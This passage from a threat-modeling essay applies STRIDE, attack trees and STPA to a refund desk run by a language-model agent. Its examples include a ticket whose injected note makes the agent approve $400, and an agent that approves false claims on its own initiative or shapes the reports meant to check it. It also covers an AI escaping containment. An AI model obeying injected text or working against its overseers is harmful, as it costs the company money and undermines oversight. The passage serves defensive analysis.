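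Their basic method also models only whether a message arrives, not what it contains. For the refund desk, it could show that an attacker needs both the clerk's password and the hardware key, but it couldn't represent a ticket whose text makes the refund service send money.

Ivanova and colleagues generate attack trees from models that cover staff as well as buildings, access rights and policies, so the trees can include social engineering. They describe the trees as complete "with respect to the model".

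Katja Tuma applied a similar idea to data-flow diagrams. Her thesis, *Towards Efficiency and Quality Assurance in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*, introduces SecDFD, which adds security labels to a diagram and "contracts" to the elements that handle sensitive data. At the refund desk, the analyst could label customers' payment details as private and the status message as public. Software then follows the labels along the arrows and checks whether private data could reach a public place. This analysis gives completeness guarantees for information disclosure within the modeled system. It wouldn't detect Kocher's attack, because the diagram has no arrow for elapsed time. Tuma also presents a separate extended diagram for eSTRIDE, but says eSTRIDE isn't suitable for achieving full coverage.

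All these guarantees mean that the software, if it works correctly, finds every attack of the relevant kind that the model can express. It gives no information about attacks outside the model.

### What it means for a tree to be correct

People still create most attack trees. *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023) argues that hidden or subjective assumptions in such a tree can make it impossible to tell whether it includes the most relevant attacks. If the system has a formal model, however, software can compare the tree with that model.

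Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017), in *Is my attack tree correct?*, define what counts as a successful comparison. They replace the short text at each node with a starting condition and a final condition, then compare the paths through the system that achieve the node's goal with the paths its children describe.

| Property | Definition | Meaning for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | At least one path is in both sets | The children include a real attack |
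| Under-Match | Every path the children describe achieves the goal | Every attack listed is real |
| Over-Match | The children describe every path that achieves the goal | No attack is missing |
| Match | The two sets are the same | Every attack listed is real, and none is missing |

Audinot and colleagues use the example of a building with a safe in an inner room. An intruder can enter through a side window or through two locked doors, switching off a camera on the way. A tree with these two branches is complete at its top level if the model contains no other entrance. When they add a roof window to the model, a tree whose branches apply only when the roof window is closed still has Under-Match but loses Over-Match. In a real building, the roof window would have been there all along, and the tree would have passed the first comparison because the model also left it out.

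Under-Match is enough for someone who wants to find a vulnerability, but a defender designing countermeasures needs Over-Match. The refund desk's tree would fail Over-Match because it omits the insider who edits a stored ticket. Audinot and colleagues expect that trees made by people will rarely have full Match, since experts work from example attacks, reuse older trees and know the system imperfectly. Checking can also be slow. The time grows manageably with the size of the model for OR nodes and ordered steps, but checking Meet for unordered AND nodes is NP-hard, as is calculating costs for trees with shared steps.

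Their way of handling uncertainty could help even a team without formal tools. When the analyst doesn't know whether the side window will be open, the model leaves this unspecified and the comparison includes both cases. The refund desk's team could likewise look for threats both with the audit log on the same machine and with it on a central server.

### What each starting point misses

An analyst can also start from past intrusions or from a formal statement of the attacker's powers.

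A list derived from the refund desk's diagram would probably miss the fake call from the IT department. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue would include it, because investigators have seen intruders use the telephone in this way. An analyst could find the call there without having imagined it or put a telephone on the diagram.

A catalogue of past intrusions would miss an attack that nobody has tried. In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in which two people prove their identities to each other with encrypted messages. Seventeen years later, Gavin Lowe found that a dishonest participant could break it. If Alice starts a session with Mallory, Mallory can pass her messages on to Bob in a new session and use her replies to convince Bob that he is talking to Alice. Lowe then showed that a model checker could find the attack automatically. No well-known intrusion has used this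 attack, so a search through past intrusions would probably not have revealed it.

A catalogue also misses attacks that nobody detects. Researchers who discovered Spectre and Meltdown warned that the attacks leave no trace in ordinary log files, and they could not say whether anyone had used them before 2018.

Formal analysis misses any attack that needs a power its modelled attacker lacks. The Dolev–Yao attacker can't measure time, so a proof against it doesn't rule out Kocher's timing attack. Formal analysis can also miss attacks that exploit behaviour left out of the model. Researchers had proved that the procedure by which devices join a protected Wi-Fi network keeps the encryption key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could resend one message and make a device install the same key twice. The device then reset its counters and encrypted new data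 in a way that could expose that data. The key stayed secret, but the proof didn't cover how often a device installs it.

These differences are a good reason to combine the methods. At the refund desk, the team could apply STRIDE to the diagram, search the catalogue for ways to deceive a clerk, and use a formal tool only for the messages to the payment provider. That exchange is small enough to specify exactly, and a replayed instruction there would cost money. Lists made from different starting points are also less likely to share gaps than lists made by two teams using the same STRIDE tables.

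Different methods can still miss the same threats. Before 2018, a team that used all three methods would probably have missed Spectre. The refund desk therefore also needs defences that work whatever the attack. A daily limit on refunds caps the loss whether the attacker bribes a clerk, edits a ticket or uses a method that nobody has thought of.

### Does a useful list have to be complete?

Practitioners often reply that completeness is the wrong standard. Shostack defended Microsoft's method as useful rather than as the right one, and Howard reports finding insecure designs with every customer he visited. One customer, a law enforcement organisation, already knew of a flaw and wanted to see whether the method would reveal it. The session revealed it in 20 minutes and also uncovered three more. The customer who had given up on function calls found three unmitigated problems in a critical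 application in 45 minutes.

These are a practitioner's anecdotes about his own sessions, and he couldn't count what the sessions missed. But they show that a short analysis can be worth the time. The customer with the unauthenticated devices benefited from learning about them without needing a complete list.

How much an incomplete list helps depends on the attacker. Someone who tries the same few methods on many companies will often move on when those methods fail, so removing the common weaknesses stops many attacks. An attacker who wants something from one company will keep looking, and may find an attack the team left off its list.

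## Adapting the methods to systems built on language models

Suppose the company replaces the refund desk's clerk with a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The agent reads each claim, decides whether to pay it and sends its decision to the refund service. The attackers are the same customers, thieves and dishonest employees as before, and the model is a component they can exploit. This list of attackers relies on the security assumption that the model doesn't work against the company on its own initiative.

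### The refund desk with an agent

The clerk was an external entity, but the analyst draws the agent as a process because it is running code. The agent takes over the clerk's two flows, receiving tickets from the refund service and sending back approvals. It also reads a customer's earlier claims directly from the ticket database and keeps notes from one claim to the next in a new data store, the agent memory. Writing and reading those notes requires two more flows.

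| Element type | With the clerk | With the agent | Pairs with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | 3 | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Data flow | 9 | 12 | 12 × 3 = 36 |
| Data store | 2 | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Log, in addition | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Process | 2 | 3 | 3 × 6 = 18 |
| Total | 16 | 20 | 68 |

Removing the clerk takes away 2 pairs. The agent adds 6, its memory adds 3 and the new flows add 9, so the total rises from 52 to 68.

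Ordinary STRIDE still finds useful threats here. One of the new pairs is tampering with the flow from the ticket database to the agent. The refund service rejects any ticket whose authentication code doesn't match, but the agent's direct connection bypasses that check. An insider could edit a customer's old tickets to show a long record of honest claims, and the agent would take that record into account. The team can fix this by having the agent's program check the codes too.

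The analysis should also consider repudiation by the agent. The audit log records that the agent approved a refund, but asking a language model afterwards why it did so doesn't produce a reliable answer. The log should therefore also keep the text that was in the agent's context when it made the decision.

The clerk confirmed each approval by pressing a hardware key. That defence no longer works, because nobody is there to press a key for the agent, which signs in with a stored credential that an intruder could copy.

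### A ticket that gives orders

In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a customer with a $40 claim writes that the item arrived broken, then adds a note telling the refund assistant that a manager has approved $400 and that no receipt is needed. The assistant follows the note and approves $400.

Nobody altered the ticket on its way to the agent, so its authentication code is valid. The customer signed in under their own name, and the approval came from the agent. An analyst could still argue for any of three STRIDE categories, and each suggests a different defence.

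| Category | Argument for it | Defence it suggests | Effect on this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | The customer has changed the instructions the agent works from | Authentication codes and control over who can edit tickets | None, because the ticket is exactly what the customer wrote |
| Spoofing | The note pretends to come from the company | Stronger sign-in, or a label showing the source of each text | Sign-in has no effect, and a label helps only if the model respects it |
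| Elevation of privilege | The customer has gained the power to approve a refund | Limits on what the agent can approve, enforced by the refund service | Caps the loss even if the agent follows the note |

Elevation of privilege is the most useful choice for this ticket because its defence doesn't depend on the model. The refund service can look up the purchase price and refuse to pay more than $40. It can also hold large refunds until a person approves them.

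That choice fits only because of the instruction in the note. If another ticket told the agent to copy a stranger's address into the payment reference, the address would appear on the attacker's bank statement, which would be information disclosure. A note that makes the agent reread the whole database for every claim causes denial of service. One that makes it write "this customer never needs a receipt" in its memory tampers with a data store.

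Each STRIDE category describes a property that an attack violates. Prompt injection is a way of carrying out an attack and can violate any of these properties, so an analyst who records it only under elevation of privilege may miss its other consequences. Prompt injection works better as a leaf that can appear in several of the threat trees.

### Instructions and data in one channel

Library functions that always pass ticket text as data protect the refund service from commands hidden in tickets. A language model has no equivalent protection. The agent's program joins the company's instructions, the ticket and the notes from memory into one input, and the model produces its answer from all of it. Developers can label the parts, and training can make a model more likely to follow the labels, but neither guarantees that the model will treat a customer's sentence only as information.

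Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* identifies a fundamental change in how systems handle untrusted input. Traditional software treats this input as data, but an AI system receives conversation and instructions in a single stream, so hostile text can work as a command. Images and audio can carry such commands too.

This makes the trust boundary hard to place. If the agent replaces the clerk on the diagram, the boundary runs between the agent and the ticket database. The customer's text crosses that boundary and can then influence the agent's decision, its notes and any later decision that uses those notes. Microsoft's 2008 minimum, which covered every element that touches a boundary, would include 40 of the 68 pairs. It would cover the agent but not the agent's approval, because the agent and the refund service are on the same side of the boundary.

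A safer drawing puts the agent and its memory on the other side of the boundary, with the front end and the ticket database. The approval then crosses the boundary, so the analyst has to consider how the refund service should handle an approval that a customer may have dictated. The service should check it as carefully as a request from the customer. The total number of pairs remains 68, since boundaries don't add any.

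Microsoft also recommends treating the step that assembles the prompt, the text given to the model, as a security boundary. It says AI systems often fail between components, where developers assume they have control but haven't enforced it. At the refund desk, the analyst could draw the step that combines rules, tickets and notes as a separate process, so that somebody has to examine what goes into it.

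### New meanings for the six letters

One way to adapt STRIDE is to keep its letters and give them new meanings. Two separate frameworks, both called STRIDE-AI, do this.

In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, Mauri and Damiani (2022) start with the assets that a machine-learning system uses or produces at each stage of its life, such as training data and the trained model. To work out how each asset could fail, they use failure mode and effects analysis, a method from reliability engineering that lists the ways a part can fail and the consequences. They then match each failure to the security property it violates, which determines the type of threat.

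The method suits companies that train their own models, because a company that rents a model from a supplier controls few of these assets. The evidence for the method is also limited. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) point out that the evaluation covered a single use case and involved no users.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, redefine the letters more directly.

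| Original category | New meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service offers free access to GPT-4 and records users' code |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | Somebody plants hidden triggers in training data |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Without logs, nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patients' data |
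| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially designed inputs maximise energy use and delay |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt makes a model ignore its safety training |

They classify prompt injection as alignment bypass. The refund ticket doesn't fit this category well, because approving refunds is the agent's job and following the note doesn't require it to go against any safety training. The analyst also needs to keep the categories' original meanings in mind, because model poisoning doesn't cover an insider who edits a stored ticket, and model impersonation doesn't cover a thief who signs in as an employee.

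Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the framework on a test chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. After they stripped markup from the emails and enclosed the text in tags that identified it as an email, the success rate fell to 15%.

This result is better evidence about the two defences than about the framework. Security researchers already knew about prompt injection, and the study didn't compare STRIDE-AI with ordinary STRIDE or count the threats STRIDE-AI missed. The study also used only one small model, and its fixed set of prompts can't show what happens when an attacker learns about the tags and writes a message to defeat them.

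Nor is 15% low enough for the refund desk. If each attempt succeeds independently with that probability, a customer who files ten hostile tickets has a chance of

1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 0.80

that at least one will work. Real attempts may not be independent, but they cost almost nothing to make. The company would still need the limits in the refund service.

### A seventh category

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. These include prompt injection, unsafe tool use, subversion of the model's reasoning, and context poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in what the agent reads or remembers.

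This gives the refund ticket an obvious category, and an analyst who sees an A beside the agent is unlikely to forget prompt injection. But unlike the original letters, the A doesn't correspond to a single property to protect, so the team still has to decide whether to protect the agent's instructions, label their sources or limit the agent's authority.

ASTRIDE is also an automated tool. Models that can interpret images look for threats in a diagram of the system, and a language model combines their results. Bandara and colleagues trained and tested the image models on about 1,200 synthetic records. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before training, and after it, also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use.

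The paper claims the tool is accurate but supports this with training curves and sample outputs instead of measurements of precision or recall. The curves also show signs of overfitting, meaning a model does better on its training examples than on new ones.

*PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026) similarly adds attacks on trained models to LINDDUN, a method that is roughly the equivalent of STRIDE for privacy threats.

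### New assets on the diagram

Von der Assen and colleagues developed ThreatFinderAI, a tool that gives analysts 72 symbols for drawing AI assets, such as training data, models and prompts, in their diagrams. The tool reads the symbols in a finished diagram and looks up related threats in public catalogues from OWASP (a non-profit that publishes free security guidance), the European Union's cybersecurity agency and MITRE, whose ATLAS catalogue is the AI counterpart of ATT&CK.

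To test ThreatFinderAI, four experts first analysed a healthcare platform for sharing clinical data and training models, and found 44 threats. Seven people without security expertise then used it on the same platform. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI, had found all the relevant threats.

This result is encouraging, but the tool's catalogue contained 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have had perfect recall and 46% precision (44 of 96). Von der Assen and colleagues say that users still had to discard less relevant threats, but they don't report how well participants did this. The experiment therefore shows that the catalogue can remind beginners of known threats, but not how well beginners can judge which ones are relevant.

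The second test concerned a law firm that was considering a language model for drafting objection letters. The team chose customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as the goal. After further filtering, three threats remained:

- Customer data could leak through the prompt.
- Sensitive data could appear in a letter.
- Someone could steal data from the existing customer database.

These led to sensible controls, such as removing personal details before the text reaches the model. But the team set aside the case files because they came from an outside service and were not directly critical to the company. The model still has to read those files, so one could contain an injected instruction. An analyst at the refund desk could make the same mistake by concentrating on the money and ignoring the "reason for refund" box, which is useful to a thief only as a way to attack the system.

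The tool then simulated the financial losses from the remaining risks. For lost customers, the estimates went up to five incidents in ten years and 500,000 Swiss francs per incident, or 2.5 million in total. Yet the simulation's pessimistic figure, which losses would be expected to exceed one time in five, was 2.67 million. This is hard to reconcile with the 90% confidence stated for the estimates, so someone should check the calculation before using the totals.

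### Guides for agents

OWASP has published broader guides for systems that can act. *Agentic AI* (2025) includes a reference architecture, a classification of threats, mitigations and example threat models. One of the threats is overwhelming the people who oversee an agent. This could defeat human approval, one of the refund desk's best defences, because someone who has to approve 300 refunds a day may stop reading the requests. *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the same classification to systems of several agents working together.

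*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduces MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into layers, such as the underlying model, its data and the software that runs the agent. The analyst looks for threats in each layer and then considers how the layers interact. In the refund ticket attack, looking at each layer alone might not reveal the whole path, because the attack enters as data, changes the model's output and does its damage through the refund service.

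MAESTRO has since grown from seven layers to ten, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry association that publishes it. The Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes a tool that applies the framework to an agent's code, so a team can repeat the analysis whenever the code changes. This addresses the old problem of diagrams going out of date.

Microsoft's current guidance gives more advice about design than about classification. It wants teams to count user trust and the correctness of outputs among the assets, and to map how the system really builds prompts, uses memory and calls tools. It recommends these defences, among others:

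- Separate the system's instructions from untrusted text, and mark that text clearly.
- Give the agent only the access it needs.
- Require human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions.
- Check outputs before data leaves the system.

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* acknowledges that such controls add complexity, delays and work for reviewers. They are meant to limit the damage when a model misunderstands something. Traditional threat modeling, by contrast, is described as assuming that teams can mitigate risks completely. That description is unfair to Microsoft's own earlier method, which allowed teams to accept some risks.

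Microsoft also warns against ranking threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do. In a global service, something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. Microsoft therefore sets priorities by impact and uses likelihood to choose the response. The refund desk has far fewer interactions, but an attacker who can keep filing tickets is also more likely to succeed eventually.

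These guides are based mainly on professional experience and worked examples. An example can show a team how to use a guide, but it can't establish how many threats the team would miss or whether ten layers work better than seven.

### Attack trees with severity scores

Attack trees need less adaptation, because the analyst doesn't have to put each step in a category. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break*, built attack-defence trees for a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and has access to health records. They had already listed its threats using STRIDE-per-element, MITRE ATLAS and an OWASP list. They grouped these threats under three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to records.

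Each path through a tree has a precondition, such as gaining control of what reaches the model, followed by an execution step, such as injecting a prompt. Nagaraja and Bahsi scored these with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a common standard for rating vulnerabilities. Its exploitability score, which goes up to about 3.9, is higher for attacks that work over a network, are simple, and need no special privileges or help from a user.

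For OR, they take the highest score, since the attacker can choose the easiest option. When several steps must succeed, they take the lowest, which belongs to the hardest step. The calculation for prompt injection goes as follows:

1. The attacker has five ways to control the prompt. The easiest is to take over a user's computer, which scores 3.89.
2. Injecting the prompt also scores 3.89.
3. Both steps are necessary, so the path gets the lower score, which is again 3.89.
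4. The harm to medical procedures adds 3.60, for a total of 7.5 out of 10 after rounding up.

Defending against all five ways of controlling the prompt reduces the path's exploitability score to 1.62. Defending only the injection step, for example by separating instructions from data, reduces it to 2.22. Using both defences and adding human approval gives 1.62, the same as the first defence alone.

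The refund desk would need to rank its defences differently. One of the five preconditions in the healthcare tree is a malicious user, and the hospital can make that attack harder by restricting what each account can do. The refund desk has to accept tickets from the public, so an attacker can put hostile text in the prompt even if other people's computers and accounts are protected. Human approval could therefore be one of the company's most valuable defences, even though it adds nothing to the healthcare score once the preconditions are protected.

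Many of the healthcare attack paths scored close to 7.5, including attacks on users' sessions and on the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks. Nagaraja and Bahsi say this is partly because they modelled attacks that work over a network and assumed no defences. They recommend looking at how defences change a score instead of relying on the score itself.

Their rule for required steps also gives a path with one difficult step the same score as a path with five equally difficult ones, whereas an attack tree that adds up the costs of the steps would distinguish them. The scores for individual steps come from similar known vulnerabilities in other products, so they are analogies, not measurements of the assistant.

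### Three methods on one industrial system

Most of this evidence comes from the people who developed the methods. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, a July 2026 study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, compares three methods that none of the researchers had developed. They chose the methods after a literature search in June 2025, too early to include ASTRIDE.

The system, which belongs to a small or medium-sized company, reads customers' emails and attachments and produces market reports. Language models support some of this work. The system's diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities. The basic STRIDE-per-element table would give it 166 pairs, more than twice as many as the refund desk with an agent. The researchers examined only four processes that use a language model and the 11 flows connected to them.

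They applied these methods:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups assets under data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- ADMIn classifies attacks by whether they target datasets, models or inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI adds AI assets to the diagram and looks up threats in its catalogues.

The researchers then checked the results against OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of major risks in systems that use language models. The table shows where each method found a relevant threat.

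| OWASP category | Meaning | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals private data | 4 processes | 3 flows | 4 processes, 3 flows |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A model or component from outside is unsafe | None | None | None |
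| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts data or the model | 4 processes, 5 flows | 4 processes, 5 flows | 8 flows |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the output without proper checks | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | The model has too much authority or access | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | The model reveals its operator's instructions | None | None | None |
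| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in how the system stores and searches text for the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | People rely on false output | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption | Excessive use causes high costs or delays | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of the nine applicable categories, and the other two methods covered four each. Using all three methods together would have covered only four.

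Some of the differences depend on how the researchers matched the threats to OWASP's categories. The AI-as-a-Service framework includes evasion attacks, which manipulate input to change a model's behaviour or bypass its intended processing. These are close to prompt injection, but the researchers gave the framework no credit for that category. They did credit it for data poisoning, which it covers only indirectly, through tampering. The researchers say they matched cautiously and that their interpretation may have affected the results.

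Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues highlight two areas that the methods handle poorly, the supply chain and human behaviour. The company uses a model from an outside provider, but none of the methods gave the analyst explicit ways to represent risks from third-party libraries or software packages. The methods were also weak on human behaviour, such as relying too heavily on a model's output. The researchers recommend showing where flawed output can go, who is supposed to check it and where overreliance could become dangerous.

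Two of the missing categories matter at the refund desk. The hostile ticket is a prompt injection, which two of the three methods would probably find. It costs the company $400 because the agent has the authority to approve that amount (excessive agency) and the refund service pays without checking the purchase price (improper output handling). None of the methods found threats in either of those categories, so a team that relied on them might work on filtering tickets and leave the agent's authority unchanged.

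The practitioners mentioned earlier, who preferred a method supported by a tool (ThreatFinderAI), were seven members of this company's development team. They said the most valuable threats were prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". They gave all three methods their lowest ratings for finding threats that involve human behaviour. They had not used the methods but had read a report that described the results and showed how much of the OWASP list each method covered, which may have influenced their ratings.

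The study also didn't compare these methods with ordinary STRIDE. It therefore can't show whether they find more threats than an analyst would by using the original six categories and a list of known attacks on language models, as Nagaraja and Bahsi did.

Using the OWASP list as the benchmark also limits the results. ThreatFinderAI takes some of its threats from another OWASP catalogue, which may help it score well. More importantly, scoring a method against a published list can't reveal threats missing from that list. At the refund desk, an employee responsible for the agent's instructions could repeat the clerk's favour to a friend by adding a rule that approves every claim the friend makes. An analyst could cover all ten categories and still miss this threat, because nobody has injected a prompt or poisoned the model, and the agent is following the company's instructions.

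## When the AI model itself may be the adversary

The refund desk's list of attackers has so far depended on the assumption that the language model won't work against the company on its own initiative. An analyst can drop that assumption without believing that the model is malicious, because the analysis only needs to establish what the agent could do, whatever the reason. For example, if training rewarded the model for satisfied customers, it might approve claims despite good evidence that they were false.

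With receipt checks in place, the cheapest attack in the tree was to act as the clerk, which cost $2,500. The agent now does the clerk's job and already holds the credential it needs, so this attack costs it nothing.

| Branch | Cost to a thief when a clerk decides | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Receive a refund that is not owed** | **$2,500** | **$0** |
| A. Act as the clerk | $2,500 | $0 |
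| B. Bribe the clerk | $4,000 | Unnecessary |
| C. Deceive the clerk | $3,200 | Unnecessary |

The whole attack is therefore free. Making receipts harder to forge or credentials harder to steal has no effect on this attacker. The cost rises only if something other than the agent enforces a condition, because an agent that checks the receipts itself can skip the check. If the refund service looks up each purchase instead, a false refund requires the agent's approval, which is still free, and a way past the refund service, which accounts for the entire cost.

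### An insider with unknown aims

The agent works from inside the system, like the rogue administrator in Kohnfelder and Garg's 1999 paper, but has less power. The analyst drew a trust boundary between the agent and the refund service because of hostile tickets, and that boundary also helps if the agent itself is the adversary.

However, the agent's program runs on the company's machines, so it may be able to reach services that aren't on the diagram, such as a server that supplies software updates. A clerk could look for such routes too, but an agent is more likely to try thousands of them.

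Some defences against a dishonest clerk are also weaker against an AI agent. The company could require a second clerk to approve large refunds, but a second agent running the same model may make the same bad decision for the same reason. A manager can still catch false refunds by checking a sample against purchase records instead of relying on the agent's explanations.

The agent's aims are harder to model than its access. The company can look up the agent's permissions, so it knows more about the agent's access than about most thieves'. But nobody can say with confidence what the agent would try to achieve, and the threat of prison doesn't deter a language model. An attack tree needs a goal at its root, and the agent may have no use for money. The analyst can instead put the harm at the root, such as "the company pays refunds it doesn't owe", without specifying a motive.

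### Why attacker cost becomes a poor guide

Cost estimates also go out of date faster. Suppose the team left "find an unknown flaw in the refund service" off the tree because a specialist would charge $40,000 to do it. If new models halve that cost every six months, it falls to $2,500 after two years, which was the cost of acting as the clerk. The team would have to record which models it assumed when estimating costs and revise the tree whenever a more capable one appears.

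Agents can also share what they learn. An attack tree counts the effort of every step for each attacker, but if one agent finds a flaw and tells a thousand others, the others don't have to spend effort finding it.

The team could instead rank threats by how much damage the agent could do before somebody stops it. Suppose the refund service limits the agent to $1,500 a day, and a manager compares the week's payments with purchase records every Friday. In a five-day week, an agent that approved nothing but false claims could cost the company at most $7,500 before the manager's check. This calculation needs no estimate of the agent's skill or motives. It assumes that the agent can't change the limit or the purchase records, so the team should write down that assumption and test it.

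The STRIDE diagram is still useful here. It shows three flows into the agent and two out of it (its approvals and the notes it writes to memory). The analyst can consider what an uncooperative agent could do with each flow, then check whether the real system gives the agent any other connections.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Some researchers have used similar methods for much larger harms. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself repeatedly. Its successors become superintelligent, gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and use it to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

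- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

AND joins these conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents the modeled catastrophe. Lower levels divide some of the conditions further. For example, containment can fail because the developers never used any or because the AI escapes it.

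Barrett and Baum took their tree's structure from published literature, especially Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The tree therefore covers the routes that a small group of writers had already described. They added catch-all branches, such as "other seed AI" and "other failure", for anything else.

These branches make the tree formally complete, as the entry for a login token obtained "in any other way" did for Denmark's sign-in system. They also show how much remains unknown. One section classifies failed human attempts to make the AI's goals safe by three approaches, five ways of failing, and whether the failure comes before or during self-improvement, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries at the bottom. One approach and one way of failing are catch-alls, so only 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 entries specify both. The other 14 have an unspecified approach, an unspecified failure or both.

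Barrett and Baum were also unsure how some of the conditions combine, and they labelled two gates "AND/OR?". One of these joins failures of four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI. It is an AND gate if any one measure is enough to make the AI's goals safe, because all four must then fail before there is a problem, and an OR gate if all four measures are necessary.

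The paper gives no probabilities, but suppose each of the four measures fails with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance of overall failure is then 0.3⁴, or less than 1%, with an AND gate, and 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, with an OR gate. More precise estimates for the individual measures would be of little use until somebody knew which gate was right.

Barrett and Baum argue that the analysis is not fundamentally different from analysing other technological catastrophes, since it also deals with events, conditions and people's interactions with technology. That is true of much of the tree, including the decision to build a seed AI. The argument is less convincing for containment, because a superintelligence, unlike a faulty valve, might search for a precaution that the engineers forgot. Barrett and Baum report Bostrom's point that it could affect the outside world in ways that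 the designers of its containment had not anticipated. Their tree puts all of these ways under one node for escape.

They accept that their model is wrong, as all models are, and reasonably value it partly for showing where the uncertainties are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for decisions such as which defences to build first.

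### Hazard analysis without an attacker

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, comes from safety engineering and starts with who controls what. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies it to advanced AI systems. The controllers can be people, teams, computer programs or language-model agents. At the refund desk, the four stages would go like this:

1. Name the losses and the hazards, meaning conditions that lead to a loss in the worst case. Here the loss is money, and the hazard is that the company pays a claim with no matching purchase.
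2. Draw the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. The manager can suspend the agent and receives a weekly report.
3. Consider how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

For the third stage, STPA provides four prompts. Applied to the manager's power to suspend the agent, they might produce these entries:

| Prompt | Unsafe result at the refund desk |
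|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | The agent keeps approving false claims |
| Giving the command causes a hazard | The manager suspends a sound agent, and untrained staff approve false claims in its place |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The manager suspends the agent after the payments have gone out |
| The command lasts for the wrong time | The manager reinstates the agent before anyone has found the fault |

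None of these entries depends on whether the agent made a mistake, followed a hostile ticket or worked against the company on purpose, so STPA is well suited to an adversary with unknown aims. The fourth stage then looks for causes. For example, the manager might act too late because the weekly report summarises the agent's own notes, which lets the agent influence the evidence about itself. The data-flow diagram would probably not reveal this problem, because it includes neither the manager nor the report.

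Mylius argues that developers need a systematic method to be highly certain they have found all the significant risks. The four prompts stop an analyst from skipping a command on the diagram, much as the 52 pairs do in STRIDE, but they can't reveal a controller or connection missing from the diagram. Mylius's demonstration also assumes that an earlier threat model has provided the hazards. It follows one of 18 hazards and explores four unsafe commands, so it shows that the method can find causes, but not what share of them it finds.

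There is some evidence from ordinary software that the method has practical value. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months to analyze the reliability of a service. Google concluded that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is an impressive result for the effort, but the pilot did not test the method on a system that might try to defeat the analysis, as an AI model could.

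### Developers' own lists

Mylius found no systematic method of this kind in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The companies said they identify hazards through workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts. The case that no hazard was missed then rests mainly on the range of the participants' expertise. Workshop participants can think of threats that no diagram would suggest, but an outsider has no equivalent of the 52 pairs to check for gaps.

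*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, notes that the company's own report assesses four broad threat models. These include automated AI research and misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Such a rating covers only the routes to harm that the analysts considered, so readers need to know how they chose those routes as well as how they judged them.

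The same report disclosed a false assumption about a threat that was already on the list. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The article adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and changed its past rating for part of this risk to a worse one. Finding the problem required someone to check that the classifiers were running, because more brainstorming about biological weapons would not have revealed it.

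### The attack on Hugging Face

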